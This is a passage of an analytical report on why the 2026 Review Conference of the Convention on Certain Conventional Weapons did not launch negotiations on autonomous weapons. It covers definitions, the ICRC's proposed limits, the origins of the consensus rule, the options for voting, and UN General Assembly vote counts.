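# The consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the failed majority bid for an autonomous weapons treaty

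## The convention, the weapons and the decision due in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to its entry in the United Nations treaty register, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 128 states are parties. Since 2014 the parties have discussed in Geneva whether to add rules on autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if none of them formally objects. In November 2026 they had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that they finished without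 a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Most of the discussion starts from wording that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, popularized. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) described weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means applying force to it.

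The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape or electromagnetic signals around it. The weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", a generalised description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. The user chooses the kind of target and the area to search, but cannot know in advance which object will trigger the strike or when.

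A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over a chosen area until a target appears, then dives into it. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), notes that either an operator on the ground or automated sensors on board may locate the target. A munition launched against air-defence radars is an autonomous weapon if it detects a signal that fits its profile and attacks without human confirmation, but the same airframe is a remotely controlled weapon if an operator picks out the radar and orders the dive.

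This is also how autonomous weapons differ from remotely piloted drones, which still have a "human in the loop", as Heyns put it in a May 2013 press statement that Lawfare reproduced. That person decides whether to fire, even if the drone has an autopilot. The ICRC leaves out weapons whose autonomy covers only navigation, or only locking on to a target that someone has already defined. It also leaves out decision-support software, which helps a person to choose. UNODA gives the example of a computer-vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects on a screen but cannot act on them.

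Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists Israel's AI-assisted targeting system Lavender among the incidents usually cited in this debate. To the extent that officers approved each strike, Lavender counts as decision support under the ICRC's distinction, and a treaty based on that distinction would not cover it.

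The definition does not require artificial intelligence either. The ICRC considers a landmine that explodes when someone steps on it a rudimentary autonomous weapon, along with some of the close-in guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. Mines aside, militaries today mostly use such systems against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with a supervisor who can break off the attack. The ICRC worries that militaries are relaxing these limits as they add AI to targeting, build swarms and widen the range of targets. A ban on every weapon that fits the definition would cover ship defences already in service, and the ICRC does not ask for one.

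Delegations argue over single words in the definition because it determines which weapons any future rules would cover. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes two of these disputes. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which appears in the official UN term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Most other states wanted to drop it, some because they feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because broader wording might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes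 identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the rules too far. Bruun and colleagues think both disputes reflect each state's interest in which weapons escape regulation.

### A framework treaty with five protocols

The convention itself contains hardly any rules about weapons. As UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* sets out, the main treaty holds the general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties add new agreements, and the actual bans and restrictions sit in attached protocols. There are five:

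- Protocol I bans weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, which the parties amended in 1996, restricts mines and booby traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind permanently.
- Protocol V deals with explosive remnants of war, the unexploded and abandoned munitions that remain after fighting.

Under Article 4 of the United Nations' 1980 text of the convention, a joining state must accept at least two of the protocols and may accept others at any later time. In June 2024, when the convention had 127 parties, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 120 of them as parties to Protocol I on fragments, 110 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 98 to the protocol on explosive remnants. Algeria, for example, had accepted the protocols on fragments, incendiary weapons and lasers but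 not the one on explosive remnants.

A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would likewise bind only the states that joined it. A government that disliked it could let the others adopt it and stay out, but the consensus rule also lets that government prevent its adoption altogether with a single formal objection.

### From a mandate to a protocol

Three bodies handle the convention's work. The annual meeting of the parties sets budgets and dates, receives reports and issues mandates, which set out what a subordinate body must produce, by when and under what rule. The 2025 meeting set the dates of the 2026 review conference, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The review conference, held about every five years, is the most senior of the three bodies. There the parties examine the whole convention and can adopt new protocols.

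The Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, or expert group, does the drafting. Despite its name, it is open to every party. The 2023 annual meeting set its latest mandate, recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023). The mandate gave the group ten days of meetings a year to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had to agree on these elements by consensus and report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed these elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations went through it. Bruun and colleagues list its five parts: a working description of the weapons, the application of existing law, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability.

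To turn the elements into a protocol, the parties would have to agree on a further mandate, this time to negotiate, and the negotiators would have to draft articles that a conference could adopt. Under Article 5 of the convention, the protocol would take effect six months after twenty states had notified their consent, and only for states that had done so. This last stage can take years. A review conference adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (Protocol IV)* on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to its United Nations entry, so the twentieth consent came at about the end of January 1998. It remains treaty supporters' favourite precedent because the parties banned the weapon before anyone had used it.

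The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. A protocol creates legal duties for the states that accept it. A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and under the United Nations text, a party at war when the year runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. A political declaration states what governments intend to do, and a government that changes its mind breaks no law. The United States promoted one such declaration, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Creutz reads as a sign of American reluctance to accept anything binding.

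The ICRC argues that binding rules would give weapons developers and commanders legal certainty, since governments now disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. Creutz thinks that states seeking stricter regulation would get further with the great powers through non-binding texts. But such a text would not restrain a government that was determined to ignore it.

### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

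A growing number of states favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law and place limits on all others. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, call off attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions against such harm.

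Bruun and colleagues note that states still dispute which weapons the prohibition should cover, and the value of the scheme depends on the answer. A weapon that cannot be used lawfully is already unlawful. The parties said this about autonomous weapons at their 2021 review conference, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. A protocol that only repeated this would change little. To do more, it has to name kinds of weapon or set conditions that an officer can check.

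The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its recommendations in 2021, in *Autonomous weapons*, and has since developed them in more detail. It would ban two categories of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this category to include many systems that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms. The second is weapons designed or used to target people directly. A fighter who surrenders or falls wounded gains legal protection at once, and the ICRC doubts that a weapon's stored target profile can track such changes.

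It proposes limits for everything else, all of which apply together. The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. This excludes a farmhouse that soldiers are using, which can be a lawful target but may stop being one between launch and strike. The user must limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it may strike, and must use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person must be able, as far as feasible, to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. If this is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

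Under these rules, the radar-hunting munition would stay legal if its crew confined it to empty terrain for a set period and could still call it off. A version that targeted people would be illegal anywhere. The ICRC presents its limits as grounded in existing law, and they mostly are, but the condition that no civilians be present is stricter than the general rule, which allows incidental civilian harm that is not excessive. A government can accept every principle of humanitarian law and still see that condition as a new restriction on its forces.

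### From the 2013 report to the 2026 deadline

Heyns presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013 and called for a moratorium on developing these weapons. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, a note by the British campaign group Article 36, describes that day's debate as the first on the subject among states in an international forum. Governments preferred to continue the discussion in a disarmament setting, and the CCW's annual meeting took up the subject later that year. According to UNODA, informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group at the end of 2016.

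The wording of the group's mandates advanced in small steps. In 2016 the parties asked it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The group produced ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. In 2021 it met for twenty days and adopted no substantive report. The review conference that December told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The parties did not ask for elements of an instrument until November 2023, with a deadline of 2026 and a preference for the end of 2025.

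By then the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set a more ambitious target. He had called for a prohibition since 2018, and in a 2023 policy paper, the *New Agenda for Peace*, he urged states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Creutz explains that the date was set because technology was expected to outpace any attempt at governance after that. The president of the ICRC joined the appeal, and delegates were still citing it two years later, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

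The deadline had no legal force, and the expert group's mandate matched it only in the year. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the parties had given themselves until 2026 to consider possible elements "and not to actually negotiate anything". The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. If it had launched negotiations that week, about six weeks would have remained to finish a treaty on time, so in practice the deadline had become one for starting negotiations.

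Pressure to start negotiations had nevertheless grown. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, but did not specify that the result should be binding. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* urged states to use the conference to open talks on a new protocol. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September, in a form that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described as "significantly watered down". When the parties met in Geneva that November, they had a set of elements but no agreement on their legal form, and they had to decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

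## What the consensus rule requires and where it comes from

Under the consensus rule, a proposal is adopted if no state formally objects. Unanimity is stricter, since every state must vote in favour. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper for the UN disarmament office, Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain that a government can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text. In July 2025, for example, the United States let a UN working group on information security adopt its final report, then dissociated itself from four passages, objecting to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

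Asking for a vote counts as an objection, so states can vote unanimously without reaching consensus. In 2018, two states at a UN conference on the illegal trade in small arms objected to paragraphs on ammunition in the outcome document. The conference voted on those paragraphs separately, then approved the document by 98 votes to none. Ebo and Prizeman do not count this as consensus in the strict sense.

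Wide support does not override an objection. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that also worked by consensus. Some delegations argued that support for the text was so overwhelming that it amounted to consensus, but the conference president ruled that it did not.

The table shows how many of the CCW's 128 parties could stop a proposal under each voting rule. The last column assumes that 38 parties abstain or stay away, as many governments do on subjects that matter little to them.

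| Rule | What a proposal needs | Opponents needed to stop it if all 128 take a position | Opponents needed if only 90 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | A vote in favour from every party | 1 | None, as 38 votes are already missing |
| Consensus | No formal objection | 1 | 1 |
| Two-thirds majority | Two thirds of the votes cast (86 of 128, or 60 of 90) | 43 | 31 |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes cast (65 of 128, or 46 of 90) | 64 | 45 |

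Disarmament treaties that allow votes usually count only the parties present and voting, so abstentions lower the number of votes needed. To guard against decisions by very few states, the review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty require a two-thirds majority that also includes more than half of the states taking part.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

The word "consensus" does not appear in Article 8 of the convention, which deals with amendments and new protocols, or in the rules of procedure of the review conferences. In a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011), Tim Caughley, who had opened the 2006 review conference as a senior UN disarmament official, notes that under Article 8 the parties adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". States had adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote, so Caughley concludes that a new protocol needs consensus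 too.

The rules of procedure only refer back to the treaty. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) requires the conference to "take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". The parties have kept these rules from one review conference to the next with few changes.

The events of 1980 are a weak foundation for a permanent rule. Elvira Rosert explains in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, that the delegates did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. According to Caughley's Disarmament Insight post, the opponents of a strict consensus rule went along because they had few objections to the convention's terms, but they did not regard the matter as settled for the future.

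The consensus rule comes from the parties' practice. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records that when the 2001 review conference adopted its rules, the president read out an agreed statement about Rule 34, affirming that the parties had worked by consensus and had taken no decision by vote. The president of the 2006 conference repeated the point, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007). Both statements describe past practice and do not commit the parties to continue it.

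Elsewhere in the CCW the obligation is more explicit. A written rule requires the parties to the amended mines protocol to follow existing practice at their own annual conferences. Under Rule 28 of the United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), they decide "in accordance with established practice under the Convention". Under its mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reproduced, the expert group on autonomous weapons "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

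For a review conference, then, consensus rests on an ambiguous phrase in Article 8 and more than forty years of practice. That practice carries some legal weight because, under the general law of treaties, later practice counts as evidence of a treaty's meaning if it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. A state that wanted to stop a vote could point to every CCW conference since 1980. Its opponents could answer that avoiding votes is different from agreeing that votes are forbidden.

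### Whether the parties could vote

Voting even on a protocol has some legal support. In a 1995 opinion cited in Rosert's IFSH brief, the UN Office of Legal Affairs said that the failure to choose a voting procedure in 1980 created no rule for later conferences, and that the parties were free to choose a different procedure.

The conference could allow voting by amending or suspending its rules. Under Rule 51, it can amend them "by a decision of the Conference", on the recommendation of its General Committee. Under Rule 52, it can suspend a rule for a stated purpose, normally with 24 hours' notice. The United Nations report on the 2016 review conference mentions, for example, that the parties suspended Rule 43 when they adopted the rules. But neither Rule 51 nor Rule 52 specifies a majority. A decision to allow voting is a decision of the conference, so it comes under Rule 34, which leads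 back to Article 8. A state that reads Article 8 as requiring consensus will therefore claim a veto over any move to voting.

Rosert believes that Rule 18 allows a majority of the parties to make the change. But Rule 18 only sets the quorum, which is the number of parties that must be present for the conference to do business, and does not specify how many of them must agree. The General Committee is another obstacle to a formal amendment. It consists of the president, ten vice-presidents and the officers of the other committees, and in 2006 its members included delegates from China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

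A determined president might be able to get a question decided by majority vote. Under Rule 20, the president decides points of order immediately, and the ruling stands "unless overruled by the Conference". If a president ruled that the parties could settle some question by majority and an opponent appealed, the ruling would survive whether overruling it took a majority or consensus. The supporters of voting would win a majority vote on the appeal, and any one of them could block a consensus. The ruling would still have to accord with the rules, however, and the losing side would certainly argue that it did not and refuse to recognise the result.

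Caughley's Disarmament Insight post makes a more modest suggestion. Under Rule 32, the conference must first decide any motion about whether it is competent to adopt a proposal. In 2011, when delegates had two rival drafts on cluster munitions before them, Caughley thought they could use such a motion to decide which to take up first. He considered it unworkable, and perhaps unfair, to require consensus merely to amend a chair's working paper.

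A vote on a lesser question of this kind looks defensible, but the wording of Article 8 would make a vote to adopt a protocol much more open to challenge. In practice, either vote would need the agreement of every party, or a president and a majority willing to break openly with the objectors.

### Agendas, procedure and the president

Rule 34 covers everything the conference decides, including procedure. Other treaties make an exception for procedural decisions. Ebo and Prizeman note that under the rules of the Arms Trade Treaty, the parties first try for consensus. If that fails, they can settle procedural matters by a simple majority and substantive ones by a two-thirds majority.

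A CCW meeting must adopt an agenda and adopt or confirm its rules before it can start work, so a single party can delay the start. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules unless the annual meeting restricted observers' participation. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the parties spent their three days in informal session. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia set similar conditions two years later at the annual meetings on explosive remnants and on mines, which both ended without an agenda. The dispute then continued at the November 2026 review conference.

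Delegations can also spend hours on smaller matters. Reaching Critical Will complained in 2022 that they had argued at length over whether to include a document number that referred to past reports. One delegation objected when others described it as "blocking", because the word was not in the rules of procedure.

The president has wide powers over the debate but little power over its outcome. Under Rule 19, the president calls on speakers, rules on points of order and can propose time limits or an adjournment, but remains "under the authority of the Conference". Under Rule 9, the president takes no part in decisions. The conference usually makes a decision when the president announces that it will be taken to agree if there is no objection, and nobody objects.

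This sometimes lets a skilful chair get a decision adopted despite complaints, as long as no party formally objects. The automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), records an example. Russia said it could confirm the rules of procedure if observers kept to their specialist subjects and did not accuse any party of anything. Otherwise, its delegate warned, the confirmation would be "null and void". The Swiss chair noted these remarks and asked whether the committee wished to confirm the rules. Russia did not formally object, and the chair declared the matter decided.

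Once a state objects outright, the president can only suspend the meeting, talk to the objector and look for other wording. Changing how the record describes the decision is sometimes enough, but only if the objector is willing to stand aside. When Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from a 2023 UN agreement on managing ammunition stocks, the report recorded its adoption "without a vote" instead of "by consensus".

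Few governments wanted to preside over the 2026 review conference. The Eastern European group gave up its turn to nominate a president, and Reaching Critical Will (2025) linked the difficulty of finding one to the procedural blocking at earlier meetings. The Non-Aligned Movement, next in line, had no candidate either. In June 2026 the parties endorsed a Swiss ambassador through a written silence procedure, a form of consensus in which a proposal passes unless a party objects before the deadline.

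### The case for the rule, and its record

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. Many governments regard arms control as a matter of national survival and would not let a majority of other states decide it for them. Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with drawing militarily significant states into the CCW, including some that doubt the need for new rules on autonomous weapons. Supporters also expect states to comply more readily with rules they have agreed to.

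Even Rosert, who wants majority voting, accepts much of this. Her IFSH brief adds that governments opposed to arms control may slowly change their positions if they keep hearing the arguments against a weapon. If supporters of a ban met separately, that pressure would fade.

States adopted the convention and its first three protocols in 1980. The best test of the consensus rule came at the first review conference, in autumn 1995, because the same delegations dealt with two weapons under the same rule. They banned blinding lasers but failed to agree on mines. According to the United Nations press release *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995), various governments had sought loopholes for technologies that they produced or held in large numbers.

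The parties needed two more sessions, the last ending on 3 May 1996, to complete the amended mines protocol. It bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. Mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves remain legal inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. Consensus thus produced a ban on blinding lasers, which no army yet depended on, but only restrictions on mines, which many armies had in stock. Autonomous weapons are closer to mines than to lasers in this respect, since navies already rely on automatic defences against missiles.

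In 2001 the parties extended the convention to civil wars. In 2003 they adopted Protocol V on explosive remnants of war, which took effect on 12 November 2006. Rosert considers it fairly weak because it makes the contaminated country, rather than the army that fired the munitions, responsible for clearance.

The CCW has not adopted a new protocol since Protocol V in 2003, a gap of 23 years. The claim, common in coverage of the 2026 talks, that it has made no new weapons law for thirty years is therefore wrong. In a comment under Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a reader named Paul Hannon wrote more cautiously that the body had achieved "nothing of substance since 1995". One can call Protocol V insubstantial, but the amended mines protocol, which also came after 1995, is harder to dismiss.

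Those 23 years are strong evidence against the rule. The parties shelved a proposed protocol on anti-vehicle mines in 2007 and later failed to agree on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the 2021 review conference. The major powers kept taking part throughout, but this produced no further rules for them to accept.

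### Issar's critique and the reply to it

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office made a broader criticism in the *First Committee Monitor* in October 2026. In passages that Løvold quotes, Issar argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and became "a requirement without which action is impossible". Issar says this invites "strategic exploitation", because any state can gain far more leverage than it would otherwise have by withholding agreement. Russia's conditions on observers fit this description, since Russia could demand concessions on who speaks and when because the other parties needed its consent to begin.

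The history supports Issar only in part. In 1980 the question of voting was unsettled, and some states wanted to keep it that way. But in 1995 the parties already acted as if they had no alternative to consensus, even when this prevented an agreement on mines. How states use the rule has changed more clearly since then. In 1995 they fought over the technical content of a protocol, whereas in 2024 one government stopped a meeting from formally opening.

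Consensus also hides how many states oppose a proposal. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, several governments can keep their opposition quiet while one objects openly. A vote would force them to show their position.

Defenders of the rule reply that powers that lose the vote will stay out of the treaty. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty supports their argument. States negotiated it under rules that allowed voting and adopted it by 122 votes to 1, but none of the nuclear-armed states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty took part. The states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a protocol adopted by majority vote.

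This objection is serious but weaker than its defenders suppose, because a power can also stay out of a protocol adopted by consensus. How much the absence of major powers matters also depends on the subject. Ebo and Prizeman think that flexible voting could plausibly win broad support for some norms of humanitarian law, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons cannot work without the states that have them. Rules on autonomous weapons fall between these two cases, because they would restrain any army that accepted them but would not protect civilians attacked by an army that had not.

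A right to vote does not guarantee results either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences can vote but have never done so to adopt a decision, and in 2015 and 2022 they ended without a substantive outcome, largely because governments regard a divided result as politically weak. Caughley expects the right to vote to help during negotiations, because a state that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty can vote but have so far decided everything by consensus. This fits his argument, although they agree on far more than the CCW's members do.

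Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states could keep consensus for matters of substance and drop it for procedure. That would have allowed the 2024 meeting to open. It is less certain that it would help launch treaty talks, because an objector could insist that a negotiating mandate is a matter of substance. Human Rights Watch (2022) wants majority voting on both procedure and substance, in a new process outside the CCW. Rosert would keep the CCW and its search for consensus, with a vote as the fallback. Russia strongly opposes any attempt to get around consensus, according to Creutz, and would presumably object to this reform too. Rosert's threshold is also demanding, since two thirds of all members, not just those voting, would have to vote in favour. That is at least 86 of the 128 parties.

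## How many states want a treaty, and what each count measures

Majority voting would help a treaty's supporters only if they had enough votes. The four commonly used counts range from about 70 to 163 states. All of them can be correct because they cover different groups of states and record different commitments.

The largest count comes from a UN vote in October 2026. Two others come from the campaign for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and over 70 ready to negotiate on the expert group's rolling text, including 66 CCW parties. On 4 September, the campaign's monitoring team raised the count of states ready to negotiate to 76, 70 of them parties, in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The fourth count, 98, dates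 from the review conference in November. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put it at "around 100 nations".

| Figure | Who counted | Who could be counted | What the state had agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 (October 2026) | The UN, in a recorded vote | All 193 UN members | A resolution calling on the CCW parties to move to negotiating an instrument |
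| 130 (August 2026) | Stop Killer Robots | Any state | Binding rules in general, at some point since monitoring began |
| 76, of which 70 are CCW parties (September 2026) | Automated Decision Research | Any state that spoke or joined a statement in the CCW | Negotiations on an instrument, with the rolling text as the basis |
| 98 (November 2026) | A tally from the conference | The states attending, more than 120 | Support for a binding protocol, or openness to one |

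On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that "128 states have reached consensus" in the expert group, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. That figure is the full membership of the CCW, including Russia and the United States, and does not measure support for a treaty. No party had objected to the group's report, which left the legal form of any instrument open.

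### The vote of October 2026

The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, and every UN member has a vote in it. On 29 October 2026 it adopted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. Another 16 members did not vote. The five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The full Assembly also votes on the committee's drafts, and as of early November it had not yet voted on this one.

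The same site reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the draft called on CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. This is a clear request to negotiate, but the word "instrument" again leaves the legal form open, so a government could vote for the resolution and still hope for a non-binding text from the talks in Geneva.

Some governments that want no treaty have let such resolutions pass or supported them. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, a year after launching its own non-binding declaration on military AI. Japan told the UN in May 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that December it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. By the campaign's own figures, 163 states voted yes but only 130 have ever backed a binding instrument, so at least 33 of the yes votes came from governments with no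 record of backing one.

Voting yes also commits a government to less than putting its name to a proposal, so the number of yes votes doesn't show how many governments are prepared to lead. Thirty states co-sponsored Austria's 2025 resolution, and 164 voted for it in the full Assembly. At the review conference, seven states signed the paper that proposed a deadline for negotiating a protocol. Many others may have agreed with it, since diplomats often leave the drafting to a small group.

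### Four years of resolutions

The Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution is voted on twice, first in committee and then in the full Assembly. Attendance differs between the two votes, so a committee total should be compared only with other committee totals.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
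|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 in favour | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Two days of informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | That the CCW parties complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Still to come in early November | That the CCW parties move to negotiating an instrument |

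The October 2026 committee vote produced 163 votes in favour, two more than the committee vote of 2024. The highest total so far is the 166 votes in the full Assembly in December 2024. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase from that year's committee vote to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which all voted yes in the Assembly. The fall from 164 in committee to 152 in the Assembly in 2023 was probably also due more to attendance than to changes of mind, as the Assembly voted on 22 December, three days before Christmas.

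Support in committee votes has hardly changed in four years, while the sponsors have come to ask for much more. In 2023 governments agreed to a report, to which 73 states eventually contributed views. In 2024 they agreed to a meeting, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 text mentioned negotiations only as a prospect, and Bruun and colleagues note that it set up no further activity and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". In 2026 the sponsors asked for negotiations outright and won seven more committee votes than the year before. About the same number of states now accept a stronger request, which is better evidence of a shift than any of the totals.

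### Who changed sides

The most important change came from the United States, which voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025 and 2026. Israel went from abstaining to voting against it over the same period. Bruun and colleagues say the likely causes of both changes include the new US administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to the wording.

On the day it voted against the resolution in October 2026, the United States also opposed five other drafts on conventional weapons, according to 日本時事新聞. It was the only country to vote against four of them, which covered the small-arms trade, improvised explosive devices, cluster munitions and the Arms Trade Treaty. The small-arms text had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, but this time the count was 178 to 1. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported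 that both countries had opposed two other resolutions on military AI in November 2025, one of them about its use in nuclear command systems. The United States votes against so much UN arms control that it may not have been reacting to this resolution in particular, so its vote alone is weak evidence of what it might accept on autonomous weapons.

States on NATO's eastern flank moved the other way. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained in December 2024, as did Ukraine, which is not a NATO member. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) also lists China, India, Israel and Türkiye as abstaining. The organisation observed that many of the states that abstained or voted against were investing heavily in military AI. It is easy to understand why countries near Russia's war in Ukraine, or fighting in it, would want to keep their options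 open.

Yet none of these six had opposed the resolution or abstained in the 2023 committee vote, and by December 2025 only Poland was still abstaining. The war had not ended, so security fears alone do not explain why the other five stopped abstaining. A more likely explanation is the difference between the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) emphasised that the 2024 resolution moved part of the discussion to New York, with all states included for the first time. The 2025 resolution included no new meeting and directed its request to the CCW. A government that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, where it could block an unwelcome result, therefore had a reason to abstain in 2024 that did not apply in 2025. Poland's continued abstention suggests that this was not the only consideration.

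India changed its position too. It was one of five states that voted against the resolution in committee in 2023, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. It abstained in December 2024, and a year later it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. China has abstained throughout, which lets it avoid endorsing negotiations without joining Russia and the United States as an opponent.

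### Why the resolutions do not bind anyone

Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations on disarmament, but only the Security Council can take decisions that all members must carry out. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own budget and secretariat, so its resolutions could produce a report and a meeting. The Secretary-General has to act on such requests, but the parties to the CCW do not.

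The CCW is a separate treaty, and its membership differs from the UN's. About 67 UN members are outside it, while two of its parties, Palestine and the Holy See, are not UN members. If the General Assembly could instruct the parties, dozens of governments that never accepted the convention would have a say in running it. The October resolution could therefore only call on the parties to negotiate. They had to decide on that request under their own consensus rule, and even a government that had voted for the resolution could object.

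Assembly resolutions can also have indirect legal effects. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that they may provide evidence of an emerging rule of customary law, which arises from what states do and believe themselves obliged to do. The resolutions on autonomous weapons are weak evidence of such a rule. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law applies to these weapons, which hardly any government disputes, but it does not declare any kind of autonomous weapon unlawful. The Assembly could do more by convening its own treaty talks, but none of its resolutions from 2023 to 2025 did so.

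The votes are still politically useful because the UN publishes how each state voted. This record shows opposition that consensus can hide and reveals changes of position within a year.

### The 130 supporters of a binding instrument

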